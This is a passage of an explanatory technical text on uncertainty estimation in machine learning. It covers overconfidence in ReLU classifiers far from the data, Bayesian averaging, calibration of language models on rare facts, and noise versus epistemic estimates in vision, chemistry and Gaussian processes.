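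## Class probabilities in classifiers and language models

A classifier outputs a probability for each class an input might belong to, with no second output for the variance. Training fits these probabilities by minimising a negative log-likelihood, as in a mean-variance network, and they too estimate the noise, although they seem to measure the classifier's own uncertainty.

Suppose the restaurant wants to predict whether food will arrive cold, and seven of its ten recorded 6-kilometre deliveries arrived cold. If the classifier gives "cold" a probability p at that distance, each cold delivery adds −log p to the loss and each warm one adds −log(1 − p). The total, −7 log p − 3 log(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.7. In general, minimising the loss moves each probability towards the frequency of that label among similar training inputs.

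The best p would also be 0.7 after 7,000 cold deliveries out of 10,000, although the true rate would be much less uncertain with the longer record. After a single cold delivery and no warm ones, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, averaging the rates, weighted by how plausible each is after that delivery, gives only 2/3.

Doubt is harder to see in a classifier than in regression, where it widens the interval around a prediction. For a single yes-or-no outcome, doubt can only change the probability, and the result looks the same as noise. If a model predicts the outcome with probability p, the noise variance is p(1 − p). By the law of total variance, averaging this across the plausible models and adding the variance of p gives a total of m(1 − m), where m is the average of p. Two equally plausible models that put the chance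 of cold food at 0 and at 1 therefore give the same total variance as one well-established model that puts it at 0.5.

### Why confidence approaches 1 far from the data

A neural network with K classes first computes a score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, the probability of the leading class is the logistic function of its lead z, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A lead of 2 gives 0.88, a lead of 5 gives 0.993 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. The classifier's confidence is its largest probability, which reaches its minimum of 1/K only when all K scores are equal. The loss does nothing to make the scores equal away from the training inputs.

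In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type, the scores move apart instead. A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

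The proof divides the input space into regions according to which of the network's units are on and which are off. Within a region, every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A finite network has finitely many on-off patterns, so it has finitely many of these linear regions. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx moves outwards along a straight line. It cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, and there are finitely many regions, so beyond some distance it stays in one region. There, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the class's weights in that region and a_k is its constant. The class with the largest v_k · x eventually takes the lead, and its lead grows linearly with α. If its lead is 0.5α − 3, for example, its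 probability is 0.88 at α = 10, 0.999 at α = 20 and 1 − 4×10⁻⁸ at α = 40.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, and a violation in one region would exempt only the inputs in that region. The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest v_k · x. The proof doesn't use the training labels, so the growing confidence reflects no evidence about which class is right. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common form of recalibration, doesn't stop the confidence from growing, because the highest score's lead over the others still grows without limit.

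The theorem also assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, but pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters with four networks, each trained on a different image collection. They scaled up images of random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for the network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for the other three. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid brightness range, each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

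They then trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to maximize their confidence. The share of valid images given confidence above 95% fell to 0% for two collections and 3.4% for a third, but only to 50.2% for photographs of house numbers. Scaling the noise far enough still produced 99.9% confidence in all four networks, as the theorem implies, although the median scaling factor needed for handwritten digits was now 3×10¹⁵.

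Networks with layer normalisation, which include most language models, fall outside the theorem. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activity and divides by its standard deviation. Far from the origin, the activity, its mean and its standard deviation all grow in proportion to the input, so the normalised activity levels off, and so do the scores computed from it. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that a single such layer is enough to make the scores level off. Confidence then has a limit below 1, but that limit could be 0.6 or 0.9999, depending on where the scores level off.

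### Averaging over one uncertain weight

The theorem applies to a network with fixed weights. Averaging the probabilities over all plausible weights lowers the confidence, and a classifier with a single weight w shows by how much. Suppose the classifier predicts whether a restaurant's delivery will arrive cold. It gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷˣ), where x is the number of kilometres beyond the distance at which half of the deliveries arrive cold. The restaurant has few records, so w remains uncertain. Its posterior distribution, which describes the values that are plausible after seeing the data, is normal with mean 2 and variance 1.

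A plain classifier uses w = 2. At x = 10, the score is 20 and the classifier assigns cold food a probability of 1 − 2×10⁻⁹, which implies two warm deliveries in a billion.

One can instead average over w using an approximation associated with the physicist David MacKay. It replaces the logistic function with a cumulative normal curve of similar shape, for which the average has an exact formula. This amounts to dividing the mean score by √(1 + (π/8) × variance of the score) before applying the logistic function. At x = 10 the score has mean 20 and variance 100, so the divisor is 6.35, the reduced score is 3.15, and the probability is 0.96.

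| x | Plain probability, w = 2 | Averaged over w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1 − 2×10⁻⁹ | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1 − 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.96 |

At x = 10, averaging makes a warm delivery about twenty million times as likely as the plain classifier does. But the averaged probability never returns towards 0.5 as x grows, because the 1 under the square root becomes negligible and x cancels. The reduced score then approaches 2/√(π/8) = 3.19, which again gives a probability of 0.96.

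The exact average has a limit of 0.977, slightly above the approximation. This limit is the posterior probability that w is positive. At long enough distances, every positive weight predicts cold food with near certainty and every negative weight predicts warm food, so only the sign of w remains uncertain. If longer rides make cold food steadily more likely or steadily less likely, as this classifier assumes, a probability near 0.98 is correct. If the relation could change beyond the recorded distances, say because riders carry heated bags on long trips, even 0.96 is far too confident, because the average includes only the models under consideration, as it did with the courier's straight line.

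Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a general version of this result for ReLU networks with two classes and a normal distribution over the weights. Using MacKay's approximation, they showed that confidence far from the data has a limit below 1, even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain. The limit is at most the logistic function of

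‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean weights and λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. With one weight of mean 2 and variance 1, this bound is exactly the 0.96 of the example. If more short trips reduced the variance to 0.1 and left the mean at 2, the limit would rise to 0.99996. Data from nearby distances can thus make the classifier almost certain about distances at which nobody has ever delivered.

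Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on pairs of easily confused classes from four image collections. On noise images scaled up a hundredfold, ordinary networks averaged 98.8–100% confidence. Averaging over the last layer's weights reduced this to 50.6–67.5%, where 50% is ideal. This test favoured the method because they had chosen its main setting partly by checking that it gave low confidence on unscaled noise. The method also reduced confidence on ordinary test images, from 94.5–99.9% to 66.7–80.7%.

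The theory covers only two classes, and the experiments with more classes gave mixed results. When the inputs were noise scaled up two thousandfold, the last-layer method reduced confidence to 17% for a network trained on ten kinds of object, where the lowest possible confidence is 10%. For a network trained on the ten handwritten digits, confidence stayed at 99.9%. A method that treated the weights in all layers as uncertain reduced it to 56%, but needs more computation.

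A follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), traces the remaining overconfidence to how fast the score's mean and standard deviation grow. Far from the data, both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio approaches a constant and the probability does not return to 0.5. To bring it back to 0.5, the variance has to grow faster than the square of the distance, so the paper adds a variance term that grows with the cube of the distance.

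### Several right answers or no known answer

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and it applies softmax to the scores of all possible next tokens. Pretraining, the first stage of training, minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text. This pushes the model's probabilities toward the frequencies with which different continuations follow similar text.

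This makes a spread of probabilities hard to interpret. A model can divide its probability between two answers because both are right or because it has not learned which one is right. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) illustrate the first case with a request to name one princess in the film *Frozen*. They counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna in relevant text, and took the proportions, 0.67 and 0.33, as the true distribution of answers.

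Let p* be the true distribution and p the model's, both over answers grouped by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" count as one answer. Tomov and colleagues split the model's expected loss into

entropy of p* + KL(p* ‖ p).

The entropy measures how spread out the true answers are, and for the *Frozen* question it is 0.63. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model's distribution matches the true one and positive otherwise. They call it epistemic uncertainty, although it measures how wrong the model is, not how much doubt the training data justify.

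They then prove that no calculation from p alone can recover the second term. Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. If those are the true frequencies, the error is zero. If only the second answer is right, the error is −log 0.33, or 1.1. The same argument works for any number K of possible answers. At least one has a predicted probability of 1/K or less, and if that answer is the only right one, the error is at least log K.

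When a question has only one right answer, a spread-out prediction indicates error, because any probability on other answers is misplaced. A concentrated prediction is less informative. Tomov and colleagues show that a concentrated prediction is probably right if the model's average loss on single-answer questions is low. This guarantee is weak for obscure facts, where the average loss is likely to be high.

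To test the theory, they built two sets of questions that each have several valid answers and estimated the true frequencies of those answers from text, as in the *Frozen* example. Existing uncertainty methods, including ones that compare several models or examine a model's internal activity, performed close to chance on these questions. The exact errors depend on rough estimates of p*. The estimate for one question, about the three things a fire needs, is based on only 88 counts, and how often texts mention a valid answer may differ from how often people would want it.

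Ambiguous wording may harm uncertainty scores less than questions with several correct answers do. In *MAQA* (2024), the scores lost much more of their ability to separate right from wrong answers when questions had several correct answers than when the wording allowed several readings. Two papers from 2026 use information beyond the answer probabilities. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* found that adding a separate signal of ambiguity improved error prediction for every uncertainty measure tested. *From Answers to Interpretations* estimates ambiguity from the possible readings of a question rather than from the model's answers, because the answers also reflect gaps in what the model has learned.

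### Confidence on rare facts

The popularity of a fact is a rough guide to how many training examples a language model had for it. If the model's confidence accounted for missing data, it should fall along with accuracy as facts become less popular. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors increase as popularity falls, but confidence does not fall in proportion.

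*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested this by asking language models to recommend items with a stated confidence and checking whether the items existed in the catalogue. It compared users whose target item was popular with users whose target item was obscure. On Amazon products, the share of recommendations found in the catalogue fell from 52.1% for popular targets to 28.2% for obscure ones with a Mistral model, and from 50.0% to 40.0% with a Claude model. Average confidence hardly changed. For users with obscure targets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy reached 59 percentage points for Mistral and 35 for Claude. The effect was smaller for businesses on the review site Yelp, and the film data contained too few users with obscure targets to test it.

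Stated confidence is text that the model generates, so it could be unreliable even if token probabilities were lower for wrong answers. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) examined both measures on the diagnosis of rare diseases. For a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 42 percentage points on the less rare diseases to 73 on the ultra-rare ones. On the less rare diseases, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher average token log-probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. On the ultra-rare diseases, the figure was only 36%, so a rule that kept the most probable answers would have favoured wrong ones.

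The same model's stated confidence still ranked its answers on ultra-rare diseases well, placing a correct answer above a wrong one 90.5% of the time. Two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did so only 57% and 51% of the time, close to chance. Even a good ranking could help little, since at most 5% of the models' first answers on these diseases were right. When language models answered only the tenth of ultra-rare cases on which they were most confident, they were right between 2% and 18% of the time. Systems that first looked up information were right on between 74% and 83% of the tenth they selected. These systems may have selected easier cases, but the large difference suggests that the language models' errors came mainly from missing knowledge rather than ambiguous cases.

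The same trend appears with short factual questions. *I-CALM* (2026) ranked facts by popularity and compared how two small models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini, performed on the top and bottom thirds. Both gave more false answers and were less well calibrated on the rare facts, under every scheme the study tested for rewarding answers or abstentions. Under the baseline scheme, each model was wrong on 65% of the rare facts it chose to answer. Another scheme reduced this rate by 12 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 8 for GPT-4o mini, but most of those answers were still wrong.

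*Popular but Wrong* (2025) tested six models on three sets of questions and found that they tended to be more confident in wrong answers that were more popular. A name that is common in the training text can thus get a high probability in reply to a question about something obscure. The models' average confidence in wrong answers was 76.5%. It fell to 25.4% when the study used popularity to correct the confidence scores, so popularity contains information about errors that the original scores leave out.

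### Where language models are well calibrated

There is also strong evidence that pretraining alone can produce good calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, a trivia collection and SimpleQA, whose factual questions were chosen because earlier OpenAI models did poorly on them.

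Nearly all the base models, which had only gone through pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence. This held for small and large models, and for SimpleQA as well as easier questions. A model can therefore be wrong often and still have confidence that matches its accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this in terms of the loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. Moving some probability away from its most probable answer on those questions would lower the loss, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. This explanation requires the model to be able to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. It often cannot do this when it works through a mathematics problem step by step. Base models that worked this way were underconfident, because their most common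 answer was usually right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

The argument also requires that the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a likely exception. Rare facts are harder to judge, because a model can be well calibrated on a set of questions as a whole but not on part of it. If a model assigns 70% confidence to each answer on an equal mix of common and rare facts, and is right on 90% of the common ones and 50% of the rare ones, its calibration looks perfect. Lowering confidence on the rare half would reduce the loss, but those facts contribute few terms to the loss during pretraining, and the model would have to recognise them as rare.

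Most people use models trained further to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues found many of these models overconfident. In one family of models, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example answers but worsened after training on preferences between answers. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) instead found overconfidence after instruction tuning in general, on multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks also encourage guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

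This later training accounts for some of the overconfidence in the tests on rare facts, since models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude have gone through it. It cannot by itself explain why the same model is calibrated worse on rare items than on common ones. A direct test would group questions by popularity and measure base models' calibration on each group, using sampled answers as Nakkiran and colleagues did.

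## What experiments measured away from the training data

In 2017, Kendall and Gal tested how a noise estimate behaves on unfamiliar inputs by training a network on one kind of photograph and running it on another. They used two tasks that need an output for every pixel. In one, the network estimated depth, the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows. In the other, it assigned each pixel to one of eleven classes found in street scenes, such as footpath.

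### From outdoor scenes to indoor rooms

The networks for both tasks used DenseNet, a common design for image networks. The depth network learned its noise estimate from a likelihood, as a mean-variance network does, but used a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one because the Laplace penalises large errors less. The classifying network predicted a noise variance for its class scores and averaged the softmax probabilities over random draws of those scores.

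Kendall and Gal estimated epistemic uncertainty using dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units, here a fifth. Dropout normally runs only during training, but they left it on afterwards and ran each image through the network 50 times, with a different random set of units off each time. They used the disagreement between the 50 runs as the epistemic estimate.

Kendall and Gal trained the depth networks on Make3D, which has 400 training photographs of outdoor scenes with depths measured by a laser scanner. They trained the classifying networks on CamVid, which has 367 training images of streets by day and at dusk. Some networks were trained on only a half or a quarter of the images. They tested the networks on held-out images from the same collection and on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes.

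| Training images | Test images | Score | Noise estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | error 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | error 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | error 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | overlap 57.2% | 0.106 | 1.96 |
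| Half of CamVid | CamVid | overlap 62.9% | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | overlap 67.5% | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | – | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | – | 0.264 | 11.8 |

For depth, both estimates are variances. For the classes, the noise estimate is the entropy of the class probabilities, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the class scores, in thousandths. Overlap compares the predicted area of each class with its true area.

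On outdoor photographs, the epistemic variance of depth was 7.73 for a network trained on a quarter of the data and 2.78 for one trained on all of it, while the noise variance was near 0.5 for both. On indoor photographs, the epistemic variance was nearly twice as high as outdoors for both networks, but the noise variance was lower, by 23% for the network trained on a quarter of the data and by 5% for the other. This is probably because the noise estimates were highest for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges of objects, and a room contains few distant objects. The lower noise variance may be accurate, but it doesn't indicate whether a network trained only on outdoor photographs can estimate depth in a room.

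Kendall and Gal conclude that noise uncertainty does not increase for examples unlike the training data. That fits the depth results, but in the classification results the noise entropy more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, when the network trained on all of CamVid was tested on indoor images. The increase was similar for the network trained on a quarter of CamVid. The epistemic estimates rose much more, by factors of 8.7 and 5.6 respectively. These results show that noise estimates can rise on unfamiliar inputs, but that they are unreliable there because the direction of the change depended on the task.

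Even the higher entropy, 0.264, is low for photographs of rooms, where hardly any pixel belongs to a street class. A network would have about that entropy if it gave every pixel a 93% probability of one class and 7% of another.

The table has no scores for the indoor images, so it shows how the uncertainty estimates respond but not whether they are large enough. NYUv2 includes measured depths, so it would have been possible to count how many fell inside the stated intervals. Quadrupling the number of outdoor training photographs reduced the indoor epistemic variance of depth by two thirds, to 4.87. That is lower than the 7.73 that the network trained on a quarter of the photographs had on familiar outdoor scenes. Without the indoor errors, it's impossible to tell whether the indoor predictions improved enough to justify the reduction. The extra street images did not reduce the indoor epistemic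 estimate for the classes.

### The case for noise estimates on familiar images

Noise estimates did well on test images from the collection used for training. Kendall and Gal removed the pixels with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose steadily as they removed more pixels, and it made very little difference whether they ranked the pixels by noise or by epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that when a model estimates only one of the two, that estimate partly compensates for the missing one. This is plausible, since a noise output also reflects the network's errors in fitting the training images.

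Learning the noise also improved the predictions, and by more than dropout sampling did. On Make3D, the average relative error in depth fell from 0.167 to 0.149 with a noise output and to 0.162 with dropout sampling. On CamVid, the overlap rose from 67.1% to 67.4% with a noise output and to 67.2% with dropout sampling, a difference small enough that it may be due to chance.

Estimating noise adds almost no computing time, because one pass through the network gives both the prediction and its noise. A pass took 150 milliseconds on a 640 by 480 image. The fifty dropout passes used to estimate epistemic uncertainty often took fifty times as long, about 7.5 seconds, which is far too slow for a car in traffic. Kendall and Gal therefore recommend noise estimates for real-time use and epistemic estimates for safety-critical use. Self-driving cars fall into both categories, and they left a fast epistemic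 estimate to future research.

Test images from the same collection as the training data can still contain things unfamiliar to the network. In one street image, the network missed a footpath, and the epistemic estimate was high there while the noise estimate was not. In the indoor collection, epistemic uncertainty was higher on people, who rarely appeared in the training images. Such pixels are a small part of a test set, so they barely affect curves that average over all of it.

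### Retraining on fresh data

With synthetic data, researchers can measure uncertainty about a fitted relation directly by drawing many training sets, fitting a network to each, and seeing how much the predictions at one input vary. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) uses this method to study two sources of that variation. The first is noise in the training outputs, because new noise at the same inputs would change the fitted curve. The second is the choice of training inputs, because different inputs would also change the curve. A noise-only estimate leaves out both because it covers only the noise in a new output.

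The courier's bent relation shows how the second source works. Suppose there is no noise, and the restaurant fits one straight line to trips of 0 to 5 kilometres and another to trips of 5 to 10. The second line is steeper, and at 20 kilometres the two predictions differ by 3 units, or 15 minutes, only because the lines were fitted to different trips. This source would disappear if the true relation were straight and the fit had no penalty on its weights.

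Nodet and George estimate both kinds of variance from a single trained network. They treat the network's output as linear for small changes in its weights, so each input has a list of numbers that measure how much the output changes with each weight. This list replaces the row x in the leverage formula. Their first estimator, Ho, multiplies the average squared training residual by the leverage, with an adjustment for the penalty on the weights. Ho estimates the uncertainty that output noise causes if the noise has the same size everywhere.

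Their second estimator, HeC3, covers both sources. It calculates how much the prediction would change if each training example were left out in turn, which requires no assumption about the noise, and adds up the squares of these changes. No retraining is needed, because in a linear model each change equals the example's residual, divided by one minus its leverage, times a measure of how strongly the example affects the prediction. The division makes up for the small residuals of isolated examples. For the restaurant's lone 20-kilometre trip, it roughly triples the residual.

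Nodet and George tested the estimators on the curve sin(x)/x. They drew 100 complete data sets for one check. For the other, they kept the inputs fixed and changed only the noise in the outputs. With constant noise and normally distributed inputs, each estimator agreed well with its own check. When the noise was concentrated around x = 0, Ho was too low there and too high elsewhere, while HeC3 stayed close to the full variation.

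They then kept the noise constant and made examples rare near x = 0. Each estimator again agreed with its own check, but where examples were rare, Ho and the check that changed only the output noise were both far below the full variation. This rules out a faulty formula as the cause. Chance is also unlikely, because with 100 trials the typical error in a measured standard deviation is about 7%. Ho is not a learned noise variance, and it was much too small even though it already contains some of the doubt that a noise-only estimate leaves out.

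In experiments with handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, they also removed one class from the training set and gave another class random labels. A digit from the missing class had a higher HeC3 variance than another test digit 79% of the time. For clothing, this fell to 68% and varied a lot between runs. Ho did about as well. The randomly labelled class was much easier to find. Dividing HeC3 by Ho picked it out 97% of the time for digits and 99% for clothing. Even estimators designed to include uncertainty from missing data can therefore be weak at detecting it.

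### From liquid to solid boron nitride

None of these tests compares a learned noise variance with true errors on unfamiliar inputs. Chemistry is well suited to this comparison. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. It is trained on slow quantum-mechanical calculations, and researchers can run the same calculations on arrangements far from the training data to measure the model's errors.

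In 2023, *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* warned that the variance predicted by a mean-variance network does not estimate epistemic uncertainty. Willow, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*, measured the effect in boron nitride. They trained on 48,000 arrangements of the liquid and tested on 6,000 more of the liquid and 5,000 of the solid, a phase absent from training. They compared one mean-variance network with an ensemble of ten, so the extra information in the ensemble was the disagreement between its members.

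| | One mean-variance network | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Typical energy error, liquid | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Typical energy error, solid | 7.39 | 6.94 |
| How often a random solid had higher uncertainty than a random liquid | 54% | 100% |
| Calibration error for solid energies after recalibration | 0.33 | 0.0003 |

The single network's typical energy error was 37 times as large on the solid as on the liquid, but its uncertainty separated the two phases barely better than chance. The ensemble's uncertainty separated them almost perfectly. Its predictions for the solid were only 6% better, so the ensemble mainly helped by identifying unreliable predictions.

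Calibration error is usually the average squared gap between stated and observed coverage, over all levels from 0 to 100%. It would be exactly one third if no true energy fell inside any interval. The single network's calibration error on the solid was 0.33. Together with the severe overconfidence that Willow and colleagues describe, this suggests that almost none of the solid energies fell inside its intervals. On the liquid, the same network's calibration error was 0.01 even before recalibration.

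Recalibration relabels intervals according to how often they contain the true value, so a stated 99% interval with 90% coverage becomes a 90% interval. It cannot help when even the widest intervals miss, and it left the single network's calibration error for solid energies unchanged. It did improve the ensemble's calibration on the solid, which had also been poor. But the ensemble had been slightly underconfident on the liquid, so a single correction is unlikely to have fixed both phases. The correction for the solid presumably used solid examples, which someone encountering a new phase for the first time would not have.

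These data contain almost no noise in the strict sense, because repeating the calculation on the same arrangement gives the same energy. Most of what the network learned as noise was its own error in fitting the liquid data. This is common in the field. The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) cites an interpretation of the predicted variance that includes a model's inability to fit the data precisely.

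In the boron nitride tests, one method averaged over snapshots of the weights from late in training. This should supply some epistemic uncertainty, but the method separated the phases only 58% of the time. For three of the methods, including this one, force errors were smaller on the solid than on the liquid, so an input can be unfamiliar without making every prediction about it worse.

### Unfamiliar molecules

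The contrast was milder in Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2025), *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification*. They predicted logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in oil compared with water, for about 11,000 molecules. A formula supplied the true values, so again there was no noise. They compared an ensemble of three ordinary networks with a mean-variance network trained using the modified loss of Seitzer and colleagues.

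On randomly chosen test molecules, the two uncertainty estimates tracked the errors about equally well. With the network design used for the later tests, the correlation with error was 0.48 for the mean-variance network and 0.51 for the ensemble. On molecules whose basic skeletons were absent from the training data, the correlations fell to 0.32 and 0.45. The mean-variance network's estimate was still somewhat informative there, but it was much worse at identifying the largest errors.

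Teufel and colleagues also held back the tenth of molecules with the most extreme logP values. They scored each uncertainty estimate, where 1 means that the stated uncertainty matches every error and 0 means that it is no better than using one correctly sized uncertainty for all molecules. On random test molecules, the mean-variance network and the ensemble both scored above 0.7. On the extreme ones, the network averaged −8.0 and the ensemble −3.8, but scores varied so much between the five runs that it is uncertain which method did better. For both methods, the scale of the uncertainties had been set on familiar molecules and was wrong for the extreme ones, though the ensemble still ranked the errors well.

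Other results show how much an ensemble depends on its members. In *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), ensembles of mean-variance networks had a force error of 0.640 on the molecule azobenzene, compared with 0.139 for an ordinary ensemble, and some training runs failed to converge. Willow and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they modelled uncertainty only in the energies. On aspirin, the force error was more than double that of an ordinary network, and modelling uncertainty in the forces as well removed the difference.

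An ensemble's uncertainty estimate can also leave out the noise in the data. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tested ensembles of five networks trained only on squared error, so their uncertainty came entirely from disagreement between the networks. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained between 34% and 84%, depending on the data set. On the smallest data set, which had 272 training molecules, the ensemble's predictions were also poor.

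## Making uncertainty grow with distance from the training data

Willow and colleagues trained a mean-variance network only on liquid boron nitride and then tested it on the solid, but its predicted uncertainty hardly rose. A different approach is to compare each new input with the training inputs and widen the interval the more it differs from them.

The argument for making uncertainty grow with distance from the training data assumes that similar inputs have related outputs. A 4-kilometre delivery is then good evidence about a delivery of 4.2 kilometres, weaker evidence about one of 7, and hardly any about one of 20. Each example mainly reduces uncertainty about inputs close to it, so most of the uncertainty remains where there are no examples nearby.

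This premise, called smoothness, is about the true relation between distance and average time, and the restaurant can't check it beyond its longest trip. If average times jumped unpredictably from one distance to the next, the time for a 4-kilometre trip wouldn't help predict the time for a 4.2-kilometre trip. If they followed an exact straight line, the restaurant could calculate all of them from two precisely known averages, and distance from the data would hardly matter.

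*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) makes the premise explicit by assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, called a Lipschitz bound. Suppose the restaurant knows the average time at 10 kilometres exactly, and an extra kilometre never changes the average by more than 6 minutes. The average must then be within 12 minutes of the known value at 12 kilometres, and within an hour of it at 20 kilometres. These limits are guaranteed if the 6-minute figure is right, but the restaurant can't prove that it is right for longer trips using only data from trips of up to 10 kilometres.

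### A Gaussian process with one example

A Gaussian process replaces the fixed limit with a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ before any data are observed. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2) in its simplest form, which equals 1 when the two inputs are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

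Suppose there is one training input, at 0, with output y = f(0) + noise, where the noise has variance σ². If the outputs average zero before the data arrive, a natural prediction of f(x) is some multiple b of y. The error f(x) − by has variance

k(x,x) − 2b k(x,0) + b²(k(0,0) + σ²).

This is smallest when b = k(x,0)/(k(0,0) + σ²), which gives

k(x,x) − k(x,0)²/(k(0,0) + σ²).

With this b, the error is uncorrelated with y. Because all the variables are jointly normal, the error is also independent of y, so y contains no further information about f(x). The last expression is therefore the variance of f(x) after seeing y.

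With n training inputs X, b becomes a list of n weights, and the same steps give

k(x,x) − k(x,X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X,x).

Here k(x,X) lists the covariances between the output at x and the output at each training input, K is the matrix of covariances between the outputs at the training inputs, and σ²I adds the noise variance to its diagonal. The first term is the variance before seeing any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. Adding σ² gives the total predictive variance for a new output.

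The table uses the one example at 0, the squared-exponential kernel and a noise variance of 0.1. The last column assumes that the true function comes from this Gaussian process.

| x | k(x, 0) | Variance due to doubt | Total standard deviation | Coverage of a noise-only 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.091 | 0.437 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.666 | 0.875 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.983 | 1.041 | 45% |

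The noise-only standard deviation is 0.316 at every x. Far from the example, the total standard deviation levels off at 1.049, because the kernel gives every output a prior variance of 1 and the noise adds 0.1 to that variance. The courier's straight line belongs to the same family, because the kernel 1 + xx′, multiplied by a very large constant, reproduces the prediction-interval formula. With this kernel, the variance keeps growing with distance from the data, because lines with different slopes get further apart.

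The variance depends only on the positions of the training inputs, the kernel and the noise variance, not on the recorded output y. A surprising output therefore doesn't widen the interval unless it also changes the choice of kernel. If the kernel assumes that outputs stay related over five times the distance, the total standard deviation at x = 2 falls from 1.041 to 0.570, and a single example provides no evidence about which distance is right.

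For classifiers, Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, estimate the probability of a class at x as a weighted share of the labels nearby. With many examples, the variance of this estimate's error is approximately

C σ²(x) / (N p(x)),

where N is the number of training examples, p(x) is their density at x, σ²(x) is the noise variance of the label and C is a constant that depends on the weighting. As in the models that Williams and colleagues studied, doubt is inversely proportional to the density of the data. The derivation assumes that the labels follow the same rule in use as in training, so that only the inputs change. Taken literally, the formula also gives zero doubt when all the neighbours share a label, because the estimated noise variance is then zero, so the method needs some allowance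 for labels that have not yet appeared.

### Blending in a preset variance

An exact Gaussian process becomes too slow with large data sets, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples. Neural networks also tend to predict the mean more accurately. Detlefsen and colleagues therefore give a mean-variance network a similar behaviour far from the data. Their formula, which they use alongside the other changes to training, works in four steps:

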